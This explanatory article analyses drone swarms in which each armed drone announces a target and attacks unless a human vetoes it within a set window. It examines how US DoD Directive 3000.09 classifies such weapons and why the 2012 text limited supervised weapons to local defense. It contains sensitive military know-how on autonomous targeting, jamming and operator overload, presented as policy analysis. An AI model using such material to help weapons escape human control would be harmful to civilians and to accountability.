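# Drone swarms with a human veto window under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

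## What is a veto-window swarm, and what does Directive 3000.09 govern?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that find and attack targets partly or entirely without a person. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Some of the weapons it covers choose and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. An attacking drone swarm could work this way.

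A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one person can command the group instead of steering each aircraft. An offensive swarm carries weapons and goes out to find and attack targets, rather than guarding a base or a ship. In a veto-window swarm, each drone announces the target it is about to attack, waits for a set time called the veto window, and then attacks unless a human forbids it.

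### An engagement, step by step

In this invented case, a commander wants to destroy enemy mobile air-defense launchers, which are trucks that carry anti-aircraft missiles and drive off soon after firing. The launchers are somewhere in a 10 km by 10 km area. The commander has 24 armed drones and one operator. Each drone announces its target and attacks 20 seconds later unless the operator vetoes the attack.

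**Launch.** The commander sets the area, the type of target and how long the mission may last. The operator then launches the drones, which need no further order to attack. At this point nobody on the commander's side has seen the particular trucks the drones will strike.

To search the 100 square kilometers, the drones divide the area among themselves, a little over four square kilometers each, and divide it again when one crashes or finds something.

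When a drone's camera detects a vehicle, software classifies it by scoring how closely it resembles a launcher. People set the passing score before the mission. A decoy or a civilian truck with a mounted crane may also pass. If several drones have spotted the same vehicle, the swarm's software assigns one of them to attack it. By this point the machine has identified an individual target for engagement, which the directive calls target selection.

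**Announcement.** The drone sends the operator a picture, a position and the label "launcher".

The 20-second countdown includes the signal's trip to the operator, the time she takes to notice it, look, and decide, and the signal's trip back. If the link takes one second each way, she has 18 seconds. Launchers are often close together, so several drones may report at about the same time. Six reports at once would leave her about three seconds for each.

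**Attack or abort.** The drone dives on the truck unless a veto arrives, in which case it abandons that target and resumes searching. Someone must decide beforehand whether the veto also applies to the other 23 drones. If it doesn't, a second drone can find the same truck a minute later and start a new countdown.

### Consent and veto

Under a consent rule, an attack needs the operator's approval, while under a veto rule it goes ahead unless she rejects it. The two rules might produce exactly the same strikes if the radio link works and she has time to look at every picture, since she would approve the targets that she would otherwise have let pass.

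The main difference between requiring an operator's consent and giving her a veto is what the drone does when she sends nothing. A drone that needs consent holds its fire, while one that waits only for a veto attacks. She may send nothing because she is studying another drone's picture, because she is unsure, or because the enemy is jamming her radio.

Designers could reduce this problem by starting the countdown only once the operator's console confirms that it has displayed the announcement, or by having the drone abort whenever the link drops. Either rule would help against jamming, but not with an operator who has six pictures on her screen, because her link is working. The abort rule would also let an enemy who can jam the link stop the whole attack.

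Writers on autonomous weapons usually call consent "human in the loop" and veto "human on the loop", but the directive uses neither phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It calls "on the loop" closest to the directive's operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves while an operator can intervene. These matches are loose, and the academic labels don't determine what the directive requires.

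The same aircraft can also work under either rule. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the Altius as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator "on the loop" supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, so the drone needs consent even though it could apparently operate under a veto. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, goes further. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters without waiting for an operator to approve or veto the attack.

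Official language is no more exact. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, described a revised edition of the US military's joint targeting doctrine, which guides how the armed forces choose what to strike. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A veto-window swarm fits the second arrangement much better than the first, but the official's statement could be read to cover it too, depending on which decisions count as critical.

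### Why militaries want swarms like this

The simplest reason is a shortage of people. *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (Defense One, 2026) describes the difficulty as making drones useful to commanders who cannot spare troops to fly them one at a time, as Ukrainian units do. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition.

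Speed is the other common argument. According to the report that NDTV carried, the targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future war and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A veto window is a compromise because the attack proceeds at the machine's pace but a person can still stop it. It helps much less with a third worry, that jamming will cut drones off from their operators, because a veto needs a radio link just as consent does.

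Two programs from January 2026 show what the Pentagon has so far asked the human operator to do. The larger one is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a contest to build software that lets one person command a mixed fleet of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced it on 13 January with up to $100 million in prizes. Its partners in the contest were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Defense One called essentially a rebranding of Replicator, an earlier effort to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly.

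In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led DAWG, said that commanders should be able to state in plain language the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities. He also said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not specify whether the human must approve an attack or only be able to stop one, and an operator could understand what a swarm was doing under either rule.

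The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reported that later phases of the contest go beyond steering drones to finding targets and eventually engaging them. Several defense officials had told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how the drones behave.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quoted guidance to companies that bears more directly on a veto scheme. The software has to work over intermittent links, and perhaps eventually with no outside connection. It must also show operators realistically what communications they have and what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the invented swarm, an operator would be making such an assumption if she watched a countdown on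 her screen while her vetoes no longer reached the drone. The contest was still running later in 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators were testing entries live and checking whether they reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends.

The other program, Swarm Forge, held its first experiment on 8 January 2026. A lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost at the same moment. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the AI to work out how to hit them. If Auterion's account is right, the experiment relied on human consent, because the operator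 chose all three targets.

The Pentagon is building a larger organization around such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, arguing that war was changing faster than the process to support it (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A memo of 30 November gave the command until 1 October 2027 to reach its first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

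### What the directive is, and what it covers

Directive 3000.09 is internal Pentagon policy, not a law passed by Congress or an international agreement. While in force, the 2023 text binds the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and every other organization within the department. It requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in accordance with it. The directive does not apply directly to Anduril and other contractors, but it affects them indirectly by limiting what the Pentagon may develop and buy.

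The Department of Defense can withdraw Directive 3000.09 or issue a new version without authorization by statute. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text, which cancelled the 2012 version. The revision was partly routine, as the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cited internal requirements to reissue directives within certain periods. By contrast, Vincent notes that a new unified combatant command, such as the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, requires authorization by statute. The directive tells commanders and operators to follow the law of war, which would bind them even if the Pentagon cancelled the directive.

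The directive's history fits in three lines:

- 21 November 2012: the Pentagon issues the first version.
- 25 January 2023: the revised version takes effect and replaces it.
- June 2026: President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders an update within 90 days and a review every year.

The 2023 text covers design, development, purchase, testing, fielding (making a weapon available for operations) and use in combat. It applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, and it expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

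The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous, or to unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only takes photographs. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. The Department of Defense gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples, and a small attack drone that a pilot steers by video all the way into a tank would seem to belong with them. The directive also excludes mines, even though they detonate with no operator watching, as well as unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

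The last of these could matter for swarms. Software such as the Orchestrator is not a weapon on a laptop, but it performs part of a weapon's function once it assigns armed drones to targets. Just Security raises the broader problem that autonomy may come to lie less in the individual weapon than in a network of connected platforms, which would make a policy written around the weapon system harder to apply. A swarm in which unarmed scouts find targets for armed drones presents the same difficulty. The scouts would fall outside the directive if they flew alone, but it would be odd to judge how the swarm selects targets without considering the drones that find them.

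The directive clearly covers the 24 drones in the invented example, because all of them are armed, no one guides them by hand, and each can select a target for itself. It applies from the design stage onward, and how strict its requirements are depends first on which of its weapon categories the drones belong to.

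## Does a veto window make a swarm supervised, semi-autonomous or neither?

Under the 2023 text, a swarm is an autonomous weapon system if it searches for any launcher of a certain type and attacks unless the operator objects. If the veto works, the swarm is also operator-supervised. It is not semi-autonomous, even if the operator watches every countdown.

The label affects whether a swarm needs senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, but supervised weapons that use lethal force are exempt only in certain defensive uses. A company selling a veto-window swarm would therefore have a reason to call it semi-autonomous, and Just Security warns that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

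### Supervised weapons are autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on what the weapon can do alone. In the hypothetical case, the drones would keep finding trucks and diving on them after launch even if the operator did nothing.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon explicitly includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which can attack without her input. The glossary separately defines operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons that let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A veto therefore makes a swarm a supervised weapon, which is a type of autonomous weapon.

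Neither definition mentions announcements or countdowns. A supervised weapon could announce every target or none, as long as the operator can stop it in time. Whether a person facing several countdowns at once could stop it in time is a separate question.

This part of the policy dates from 2012, when the Pentagon used the term "human-supervised" instead of "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised text kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the word "human" before "operator". This probably matters little because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. A program that screened the drones' announcements and vetoed some of them would not count as an operator, so it could not make the swarm supervised.

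The first version of the directive gave a weapon with a human "on the loop" the same status as a weapon with no human in the loop at all. Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, called this a conservative policy, and a good one, in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). He was writing six days after the Pentagon issued the directive, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which was calling for a broad ban.

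### Four ways to command the same drones

The commander in the invented case could send out the same 24 drones under four different sets of rules.

| What the operator does | What the drones do if she then sends nothing | Category in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Picks each launcher from the drones' pictures | Attack only the launchers she has picked | Semi-autonomous |
| Picks one particular convoy, which the swarm divides up | Attack the trucks in that convoy | Semi-autonomous |
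| Can veto any launcher the drones find; they abort if the radio link fails | Attack each launcher when its countdown ends | Autonomous and operator-supervised |
| Can veto any launcher the drones find; they carry on if the link fails | Attack, even when no veto could reach them | Autonomous, and probably not operator-supervised |

When the operator picks each launcher, the swarm's classification depends on the phrases "individual targets" and "selected by an operator" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Under that definition, software can find, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and steer the final dive, provided that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets. A drone that sends her a picture of a truck, waits for her approval and then flies itself into the truck meets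 that condition.

An operator can select a convoy as a group, without matching drones to trucks. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds six launchers driving north together, and the operator orders the swarm to destroy them. The launchers are a "specific target group", which the glossary defines as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Once she has chosen the convoy, software can decide which truck to hit first, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system allows "prioritizing selected targets".

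Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, divided the work between operators and drones in a similar way. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate by itself.

The convoy rule is harder to apply when the vehicles split up. In his Just Security article, Noah Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm after a particular tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Tan doubts that the swarm would be allowed to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the original search area. He says the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of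 target. If the drones then broke the law of war, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved that target was responsible.

The same thing could happen to the six launchers. If a drone has tracked one of them without a break since the operator chose the convoy, it can still attack a launcher that she selected. But if a drone arrives later and finds a launcher under some trees, its camera can't show whether that launcher came from the convoy. If the drone attacks anything that looks like a launcher, the swarm is now searching for a type of vehicle, although nobody has changed a setting.

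### Why "any launcher of this type" is not a target group

The glossary explicitly excludes both a general class of targets and a specific type, such as "a particular model of tank or aircraft", from the definition of a specific target group. A swarm ordered to attack any launcher of one model therefore has no operator-selected target group. Each drone identifies its own target, so the swarm's category depends on whether it "can select and engage targets without further intervention".

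The distinction makes sense because the convoy is six specific trucks that somebody has seen, and a seventh that turns up later isn't one of them. "Any launcher of this type" also covers launchers that nobody has seen, including some that haven't yet entered the area. When the operator gives the order, she doesn't know whether it will lead to six attacks or none, or whether the camera system will misclassify a crane truck as a launcher.

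A commander might try to fix this by authorizing attacks on every launcher of one model within a specified 100-square-kilometer area before noon. That makes the number of possible targets finite, but it only limits where and when the drones search. The operator still hasn't identified any individual launcher. Her claim would be stronger if scouts had watched exactly six launchers enter a fenced depot and none leave, because "the launchers in the depot" would then refer to six known trucks. The text offers little guidance on cases between these two. Tan complains that the Pentagon has never specified how tightly bounded a group must be.

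The Department of Defense's 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) asked whether an operator could specify a target by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance, behavior or urgency. The 2023 definition settles the question for type, but not whether "whatever is parked at this location" or "whoever is firing at us" would be specific enough.

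### When the link fails

A swarm that keeps attacking after it loses contact is even more clearly autonomous, since nobody can intervene, but it may no longer be supervised. The definition of a supervised system requires that operators can end an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure. If jamming removes the veto and the drones dive anyway, the operator cannot end the engagement during a failure that the definition covers.

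The glossary counts any loss of intended functionality as a failure, and the veto the designers built has stopped working. They could argue that nothing has failed because the drones carried on as designed, but that argument is weak. The case for calling a swarm supervised is stronger if it aborts when the link drops. The operator can't reach that swarm either, but its attacks end before they do damage.

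According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. It can operate where radio control is impossible, and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A swarm designed to keep operating after losing its link to the operator would act much like a group of V2Us whenever an enemy jammed it.

### Can an operator select a target by staying silent?

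A supporter of veto schemes might answer that the operator does select the targets, by letting the countdown run. She saw the picture, knew the drone would attack, and could have stopped it. On this view, the veto window is just a quick way to record her agreement, much as a chairman obtains a committee's decision by asking for objections and hearing none. The directive allows software to find targets and present them to an operator, and nothing in it requires her to press a button.

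The 2012 wording gives the argument some support. It defined target selection as "the determination that" a target "is to be engaged", and a person can determine something without saying so. Wording proposed by Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and his colleague Michael Horowitz would support the argument more strongly. Gubrud reports that they preferred to describe semi-autonomous weapons as engaging only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". An operator who studies a picture and lets the attack proceed has arguably decided that the target is to be engaged. But the proposed wording never became official, and Gubrud thought it clarified very little.

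The argument fails mainly because the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on what the operator does. Even if she did select one truck by deliberately staying silent, the drone could still have attacked it without her. The Pentagon has to categorize the swarm before it flies, so the category can't depend on whether she was paying attention to a particular picture.

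The semi-autonomous definition also poses a problem because it requires operator control over "the decision to select". In 2023, the Department of Defense redefined target selection, from a determination to "the identification" of a target "for engagement". In a veto scheme, the drone identifies the truck and schedules an attack before the operator sees anything. She can cancel the attack, but she has no control over the choice of truck.

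A drone that needs consent also finds the truck before the operator sees it, but it can still count as semi-autonomous because the definition lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets". Under a consent rule, the truck remains a potential target until she approves the attack. Under a veto rule, the attack goes ahead 20 seconds after the announcement unless she vetoes it.

An operator's silence is also poor evidence that she made a decision. When six target announcements arrive together, she may still be looking at the fourth picture when the countdowns end. If silence counts as selection, she has selected two trucks she never looked at.

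Finally, if an operator's silence counted as selecting a target, a manufacturer could turn almost any supervised weapon into a semi-autonomous one by making it announce its targets. Some would remain supervised, such as a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode, which fires at incoming missiles when there are too many for a person to target, while an operator holds an override switch. But the directive doesn't distinguish between supervised weapons that announce their targets and those that don't. Under the directive, a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator has the power to override it, and a veto is a form of that power.

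The glossary has no category for a design in which the countdown begins only after the operator taps "seen" under the picture, and the drone then attacks unless she vetoes. The drone can't attack without her, so it doesn't clearly match the definition of an autonomous weapon. But tapping "seen" shows only that she looked at the truck, so it is hard to argue that she selected it. The safer reading is that the swarm is autonomous, because the drone still chooses the target and she has not approved it. Changing the button to "attack" would resolve the ambiguity, but the operator would then be approving attacks instead of vetoing them.

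### Swarms that can switch between consent and veto

A swarm of drones like Anduril's Altius can apparently run under either a consent rule or a veto rule, and changing a setting may be enough to switch it from consent to veto. It would be odd to exempt the swarm from review because it was set to consent when the forms were completed.

The 2023 text requires senior review for autonomous weapons, "including weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", unless their intended use is exempt. A semi-autonomous weapon skips review only if it has no mode in which its makers or users intend it to work autonomously. A swarm that offers both consent and veto therefore counts as autonomous, even if the commander promises to use only consent. The 2012 text had no such wording about modes.

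The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but its rule on modes should produce much the same result. A drone that asks for approval while its radio works, and picks its own targets when the radio fails, has an autonomous mode, even if the operator never has to switch it on.

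Weapons with unused abilities are harder to classify. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "can" do, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. If a drone can pick its own targets but the Pentagon intends never to let it, the drone seems to meet both definitions. Tan's article obscures this overlap by describing semi-autonomous weapons as ones that "can" engage only selected targets. It also notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, although they could operate fully autonomously.

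The intended modes probably decide such a case, because the exemption from review depends on them. A drone can count as semi-autonomous if its software is capable of more but offers no autonomous mode, but not if its manual explains how to turn on a veto countdown. A combatant commander can't add that mode later on his own authority, because the directive requires specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt uses. The directive also treats an autonomous version of an existing weapon as a new case for review, so a software update to 24 drones already in service could send them to the three officials for the first time.

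Outsiders may not be able to tell which mode a weapon was in when it attacked. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

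### Missiles that find their target after launch

A supporter of offensive swarms could also point to missiles that have done something similar for decades. A lock-on-after-launch missile is launched before its sensor can detect the target. It flies to where the target should be, switches on its sensor, and homes in on what it finds. The Pentagon calls these missiles semi-autonomous even though no operator confirms that they have found the right target.

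The directive classes a lock-on-after-launch homing missile as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the sensor, when it switches on, can detect only targets an operator has selected. In an attack on a ship, for example, the operator picks the ship, and the crew chooses the route and the moment of launch so that no other ship is likely to be in view. The missile's software does the final matching, but it will probably have only one candidate.

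A drone could meet that condition against a parked launcher if the operator knows where it is, because the drone can fly there and turn on its camera a few hundred meters away. A moving launcher is harder. At 40 km per hour, it can travel two kilometers during a three-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 13 square kilometers, where the drone might also find several other vehicles. Under the glossary definition, the crew should "maximize the probability" of finding only the selected target, but there is no minimum probability, so a crew could still claim that a mission with poor odds qualifies.

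This rule doesn't cover the veto-window swarm, however good the odds are, because the operator hasn't selected a target. The procedures are meant to bring a selected target into view and keep others out.

### Is the semi-autonomous category too wide?

In 2012, Gubrud objected that the policy "green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons, even lethal ones, against every kind of target, including people. By 2015 he had a more basic objection, that the Pentagon had not explained what the human must do.

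Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Drawing on a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, he says the missile can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet and identify the one ship it will attack, without contact with a person. It may also coordinate with other missiles. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classified the missile as semi-autonomous, but Gubrud classed it as an autonomous "hunter-killer". He put an earlier weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, in the same class. This small cruise missile was meant to circle over a battlefield looking for anything resembling a tank, a missile launcher or a person, much like the launcher swarm but without the veto. Its program ended in 2005 amid worries about its reliability, controllability and legality.

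Gubrud argued that even when a human has chosen which ship to attack, the missile's software must determine whether the object it detects is that ship. The software scores how well the signal matches the target, and the missile attacks if the score is above a threshold. The threshold must be below complete certainty, because otherwise the missile would never attack. He concluded that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was "fuzzy and broken".

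His argument is strongest for the scattered convoy, where the operator chose the trucks but a drone must identify them. It is a weaker reason to abandon the distinction, because an operator who sends drones after six known trucks has chosen those targets, even if the software may carry out her choice badly. If she sends the drones to hunt for any launcher, she has not chosen a particular one for them to attack.

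Gubrud wanted to call a weapon autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. That would make the convoy swarm autonomous too, since it needs nobody after launch. A drone that needs only a "Go" from the operator would be "nearly autonomous", because engineers could easily remove the need for the signal. Scharre and Horowitz objected that the same approach would cover a German Second World War torpedo that homed on the noise of ships' propellers, which would make the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that a treaty could exempt old weapons. He would have banned autonomous weapons that seek general classes of targets, including the launcher swarm with or without a veto.

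Tan proposes a much smaller change, which is to keep the Pentagon's categories and use the update ordered in June 2026 to define them more tightly, starting with the limits of a specific target group. This would matter most for the convoy swarm. It would not affect the launcher swarm, which already fails the current test.

He also asks where the Pentagon will place "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for using AI programs that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Suppose such a program analyzes reconnaissance pictures and proposes an attack on six particular launchers. If the operator approves the list, she has probably selected a specific target group, even though she found none of the launchers herself. If the program launches the drones unless she objects within a minute, she has selected nothing and still has only a veto, now over the plan instead of the attack.

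## Why did the 2012 directive limit supervised weapons to local defense?

In 2012, the Pentagon let the military develop lethal supervised weapons without senior review only if they defended a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A swarm sent out to hunt for launchers did not qualify, even if its human veto worked well, so three top officials had to approve its development first.

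The Department of Defense did not explain these limits in the directive. The best guide to them is Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons able to choose and shoot at targets while a person supervised. They described how militaries used these weapons and did not give the drafters' reasons, but their description closely matches the directive's limits.

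### The exemption phrase by phrase

The exemption in paragraph 4.c(2) allows human-supervised weapons, the 2012 name for operator-supervised weapons, to select and engage targets for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It bars them from "selecting humans as targets" and allows only two uses, "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms". The glossary doesn't define local defense, time-critical attacks or saturation attacks.

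An attack is time-critical if it leaves the defender almost no time to think. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers 10 km in about 30 seconds. A rocket fired at a tank from 100 meters away, at 200 meters per second, arrives in half a second. Some armored vehicles carry systems, such as Russia's Arena, that shoot down these rockets automatically because the crew wouldn't have time to press a button. Scharre and Horowitz say that in such cases people could not physically approve every shot and still defend themselves effectively.

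In a saturation attack, the enemy fires more missiles than the defenders can deal with one at a time. A sailor might be able to approve a shot at one missile, but not separate shots at a dozen arriving together from different directions.

The exemption applies only to intercepting a time-critical attack, so a time-critical target does not qualify by itself. A mobile launcher may drive off within minutes, but a drone that hunts it is not intercepting an attack. A commander could argue that destroying a launcher about to fire at one of his aircraft is a kind of defense. Even then, the drone would be neither on board the aircraft nor part of a base's fixed defenses.

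"Local" means that the weapon stays close to whatever it protects, although the directive gives no maximum distance. The term probably covers more than the last few hundred meters, since Scharre and Horowitz's examples include both the Dutch Goalkeeper, a short-range gun, and the American Aegis and Patriot systems, which defend against aircraft and missiles at longer range. Such defenses were also far from new. CNAS (2021), a history from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre works, dates the Navy's first work on a computer system to control its task forces' air defense to 1956.

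The words "static", "onboard" and "manned" restricted supervised weapons to places with people nearby. According to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), this meant that people there could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. Putting an Aegis system on an uncrewed ship therefore required senior approval, even if the system would do the same job. The 2023 revision relaxed this rule.

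The bar on selecting humans as targets did not rule out attacks that might kill people. A supervised weapon could shoot down an attacking aircraft with a pilot inside, because its target was the aircraft, but it could not target a soldier running toward the fence. Scharre and Horowitz mention a South Korean sentry robot that targets people, and note that sources disagree about whether it can fire without a person's authorization. If an American base had installed a robot that could fire at people without authorization, supervised by a guard who could stop it, the robot would have fallen outside the exemption even though it was defending a manned installation.

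Even campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons accepted this exemption. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013 with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, compared the exempt weapons to the Phalanx gun on American ships, its land-based counterpart C-RAM, and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which destroy incoming munitions. The organization considered these weapons "automatic" rather than autonomous, because they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, and it did not want to ban them.

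### Which of these reasons apply to a swarm?

If the commander had wanted to send his 24 drones after launchers in 2013, most of the reasons for exempting a ship's gun would not have applied to them.

The commander could not have claimed that people were too slow, because an operator who has time to veto an attack usually has time to approve it. Waiting too long to fire a ship's gun also lets the missile hit the ship, whereas waiting too long to attack with a drone lets a truck get away. That may matter a great deal, since the truck could shoot down an aircraft the next day, but the commander can look for it again.

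The operator could still be overwhelmed, for example if six drones report targets at once. But this overload comes from the commander's own drones, while in a saturation attack the enemy decides how many missiles to fire. The commander could send fewer drones, add a second operator, or have the drones report targets one at a time.

The swarm also covers a much larger area. It searches 100 square kilometers of ground that may contain villages and roads, while a ship's gun fires at whatever is flying at the ship. Scharre and Horowitz note that fixed and mobile autonomous weapons carry significantly different levels of risk, and that the size of the area a mobile weapon can patrol also matters.

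The existing weapons most similar to the launcher swarm are loitering munitions, which fly a search pattern over a wide area and dive on whatever matches their target type. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 km and flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if the crew fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy can fly 500 km at 185 km per hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search, so a commander can launch it without knowing of any particular target.

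The United States had almost no experience with weapons like the Harpy. Its Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which Scharre and Horowitz class as a loitering munition, was in the inventory from the 1980s until the 1990s. Another, the radar-hunting Tacit Rainbow, never entered service. The Harpy was the only loitering munition of this kind they could find in operation anywhere in 2015. The exemption may therefore partly reflect what the Pentagon already owned. It needed a rule that let it keep using Aegis and Patriot, and it had no weapons like the Harpy to accommodate.

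A swarm that attacks only launchers complies with the ban on selecting humans as targets, even though the crew may be sitting inside. Scharre and Horowitz say that weapons aimed at objects pose a different level of risk to civilians than weapons aimed at people. But the swarm may be more likely than a warship's defenses to hit a civilian object by mistake, because a warship under attack rarely encounters a civilian object that behaves like an incoming missile, while a crane truck seen by a drone's camera may easily be misidentified as a launcher.

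Finally, people on a ship or at a base can walk over and cut a weapon's power if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. The operator can't do that with a drone 30 km away over the launchers. She can reach it only by radio, and the same fault or attack could also disable the radio link.

In one way, though, a veto-window swarm gives a person more control than the exempt weapons do, because the operator gets a warning before every attack. Scharre and Horowitz concede that people supervising a missile defense system may not be able to prevent its first mistaken shot, only to stop it from firing again. If the Pentagon trusted that arrangement, it seems odd to distrust one with a 20-second pause before each attack.

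The exemption probably always depended on more than supervision. The Pentagon accepted weak supervision where nothing better was possible, the weapon stayed near people who could disable it, and it fired at objects coming toward those people. A longer veto window improves supervision, but it doesn't shrink the search area or give the operator another way to stop the drones.

The limit to local defense did not rule out all swarms. The exemption in paragraph 4.c(2) could have covered drones that waited at a crewed base and rammed incoming drones under an operator's supervision. The same drones would have lost the exemption once a commander planned to send them to look for targets.

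### Paragraph 4.d and the three officials

Paragraph 4.d required three senior officials to review every use that paragraph 4.c did not exempt. In 2012, they were the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US military officer.

The officials had to confirm that a weapon met five requirements before formal development and six before fielding. In the first round, they checked the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they looked for evidence that the weapon, its operators' training and its controls worked under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. The launcher swarm's developers would have had to show, for example, that it could finish an attack within the time the commander intended, and would otherwise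 stop or request more instructions.

Exempt weapons still went through the Pentagon's normal process for approving and buying weapons. Paragraph 4.d added a senior review for weapons that were not exempt.

A swarm's payload could also determine whether it needed senior review. Paragraph 4.c(3) exempted autonomous weapons, supervised or not, that used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. A swarm that searched for enemy radars and jammed them could have skipped the review. If the same drones carried explosives and dived on the radars, they would have needed all three approvals, with or without a veto.

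The 2012 directive required a review but "didn't explain how to do the process", Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023). In his commentary on the 2023 revision, he notes that the old text defined neither "formal development" nor "fielding", so a team experimenting with a swarm could not easily tell when it had to stop and apply. The old text also did not make clear which office should receive the application, and it did not require anyone in the buying process to ask whether a weapon needed senior review.

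### The 2012 rule on lost communications

Paragraph 4.c(1) exempted semi-autonomous weapons but set a condition for those on unmanned platforms such as drones. If communications weakened or failed, the weapon could not select and attack anything that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected.

If the operator had chosen a convoy of six launchers before the enemy jammed her radio, the drones could still attack those six, but not a seventh that they found on the way. The rule let them continue the mission within the limits of her last decision.

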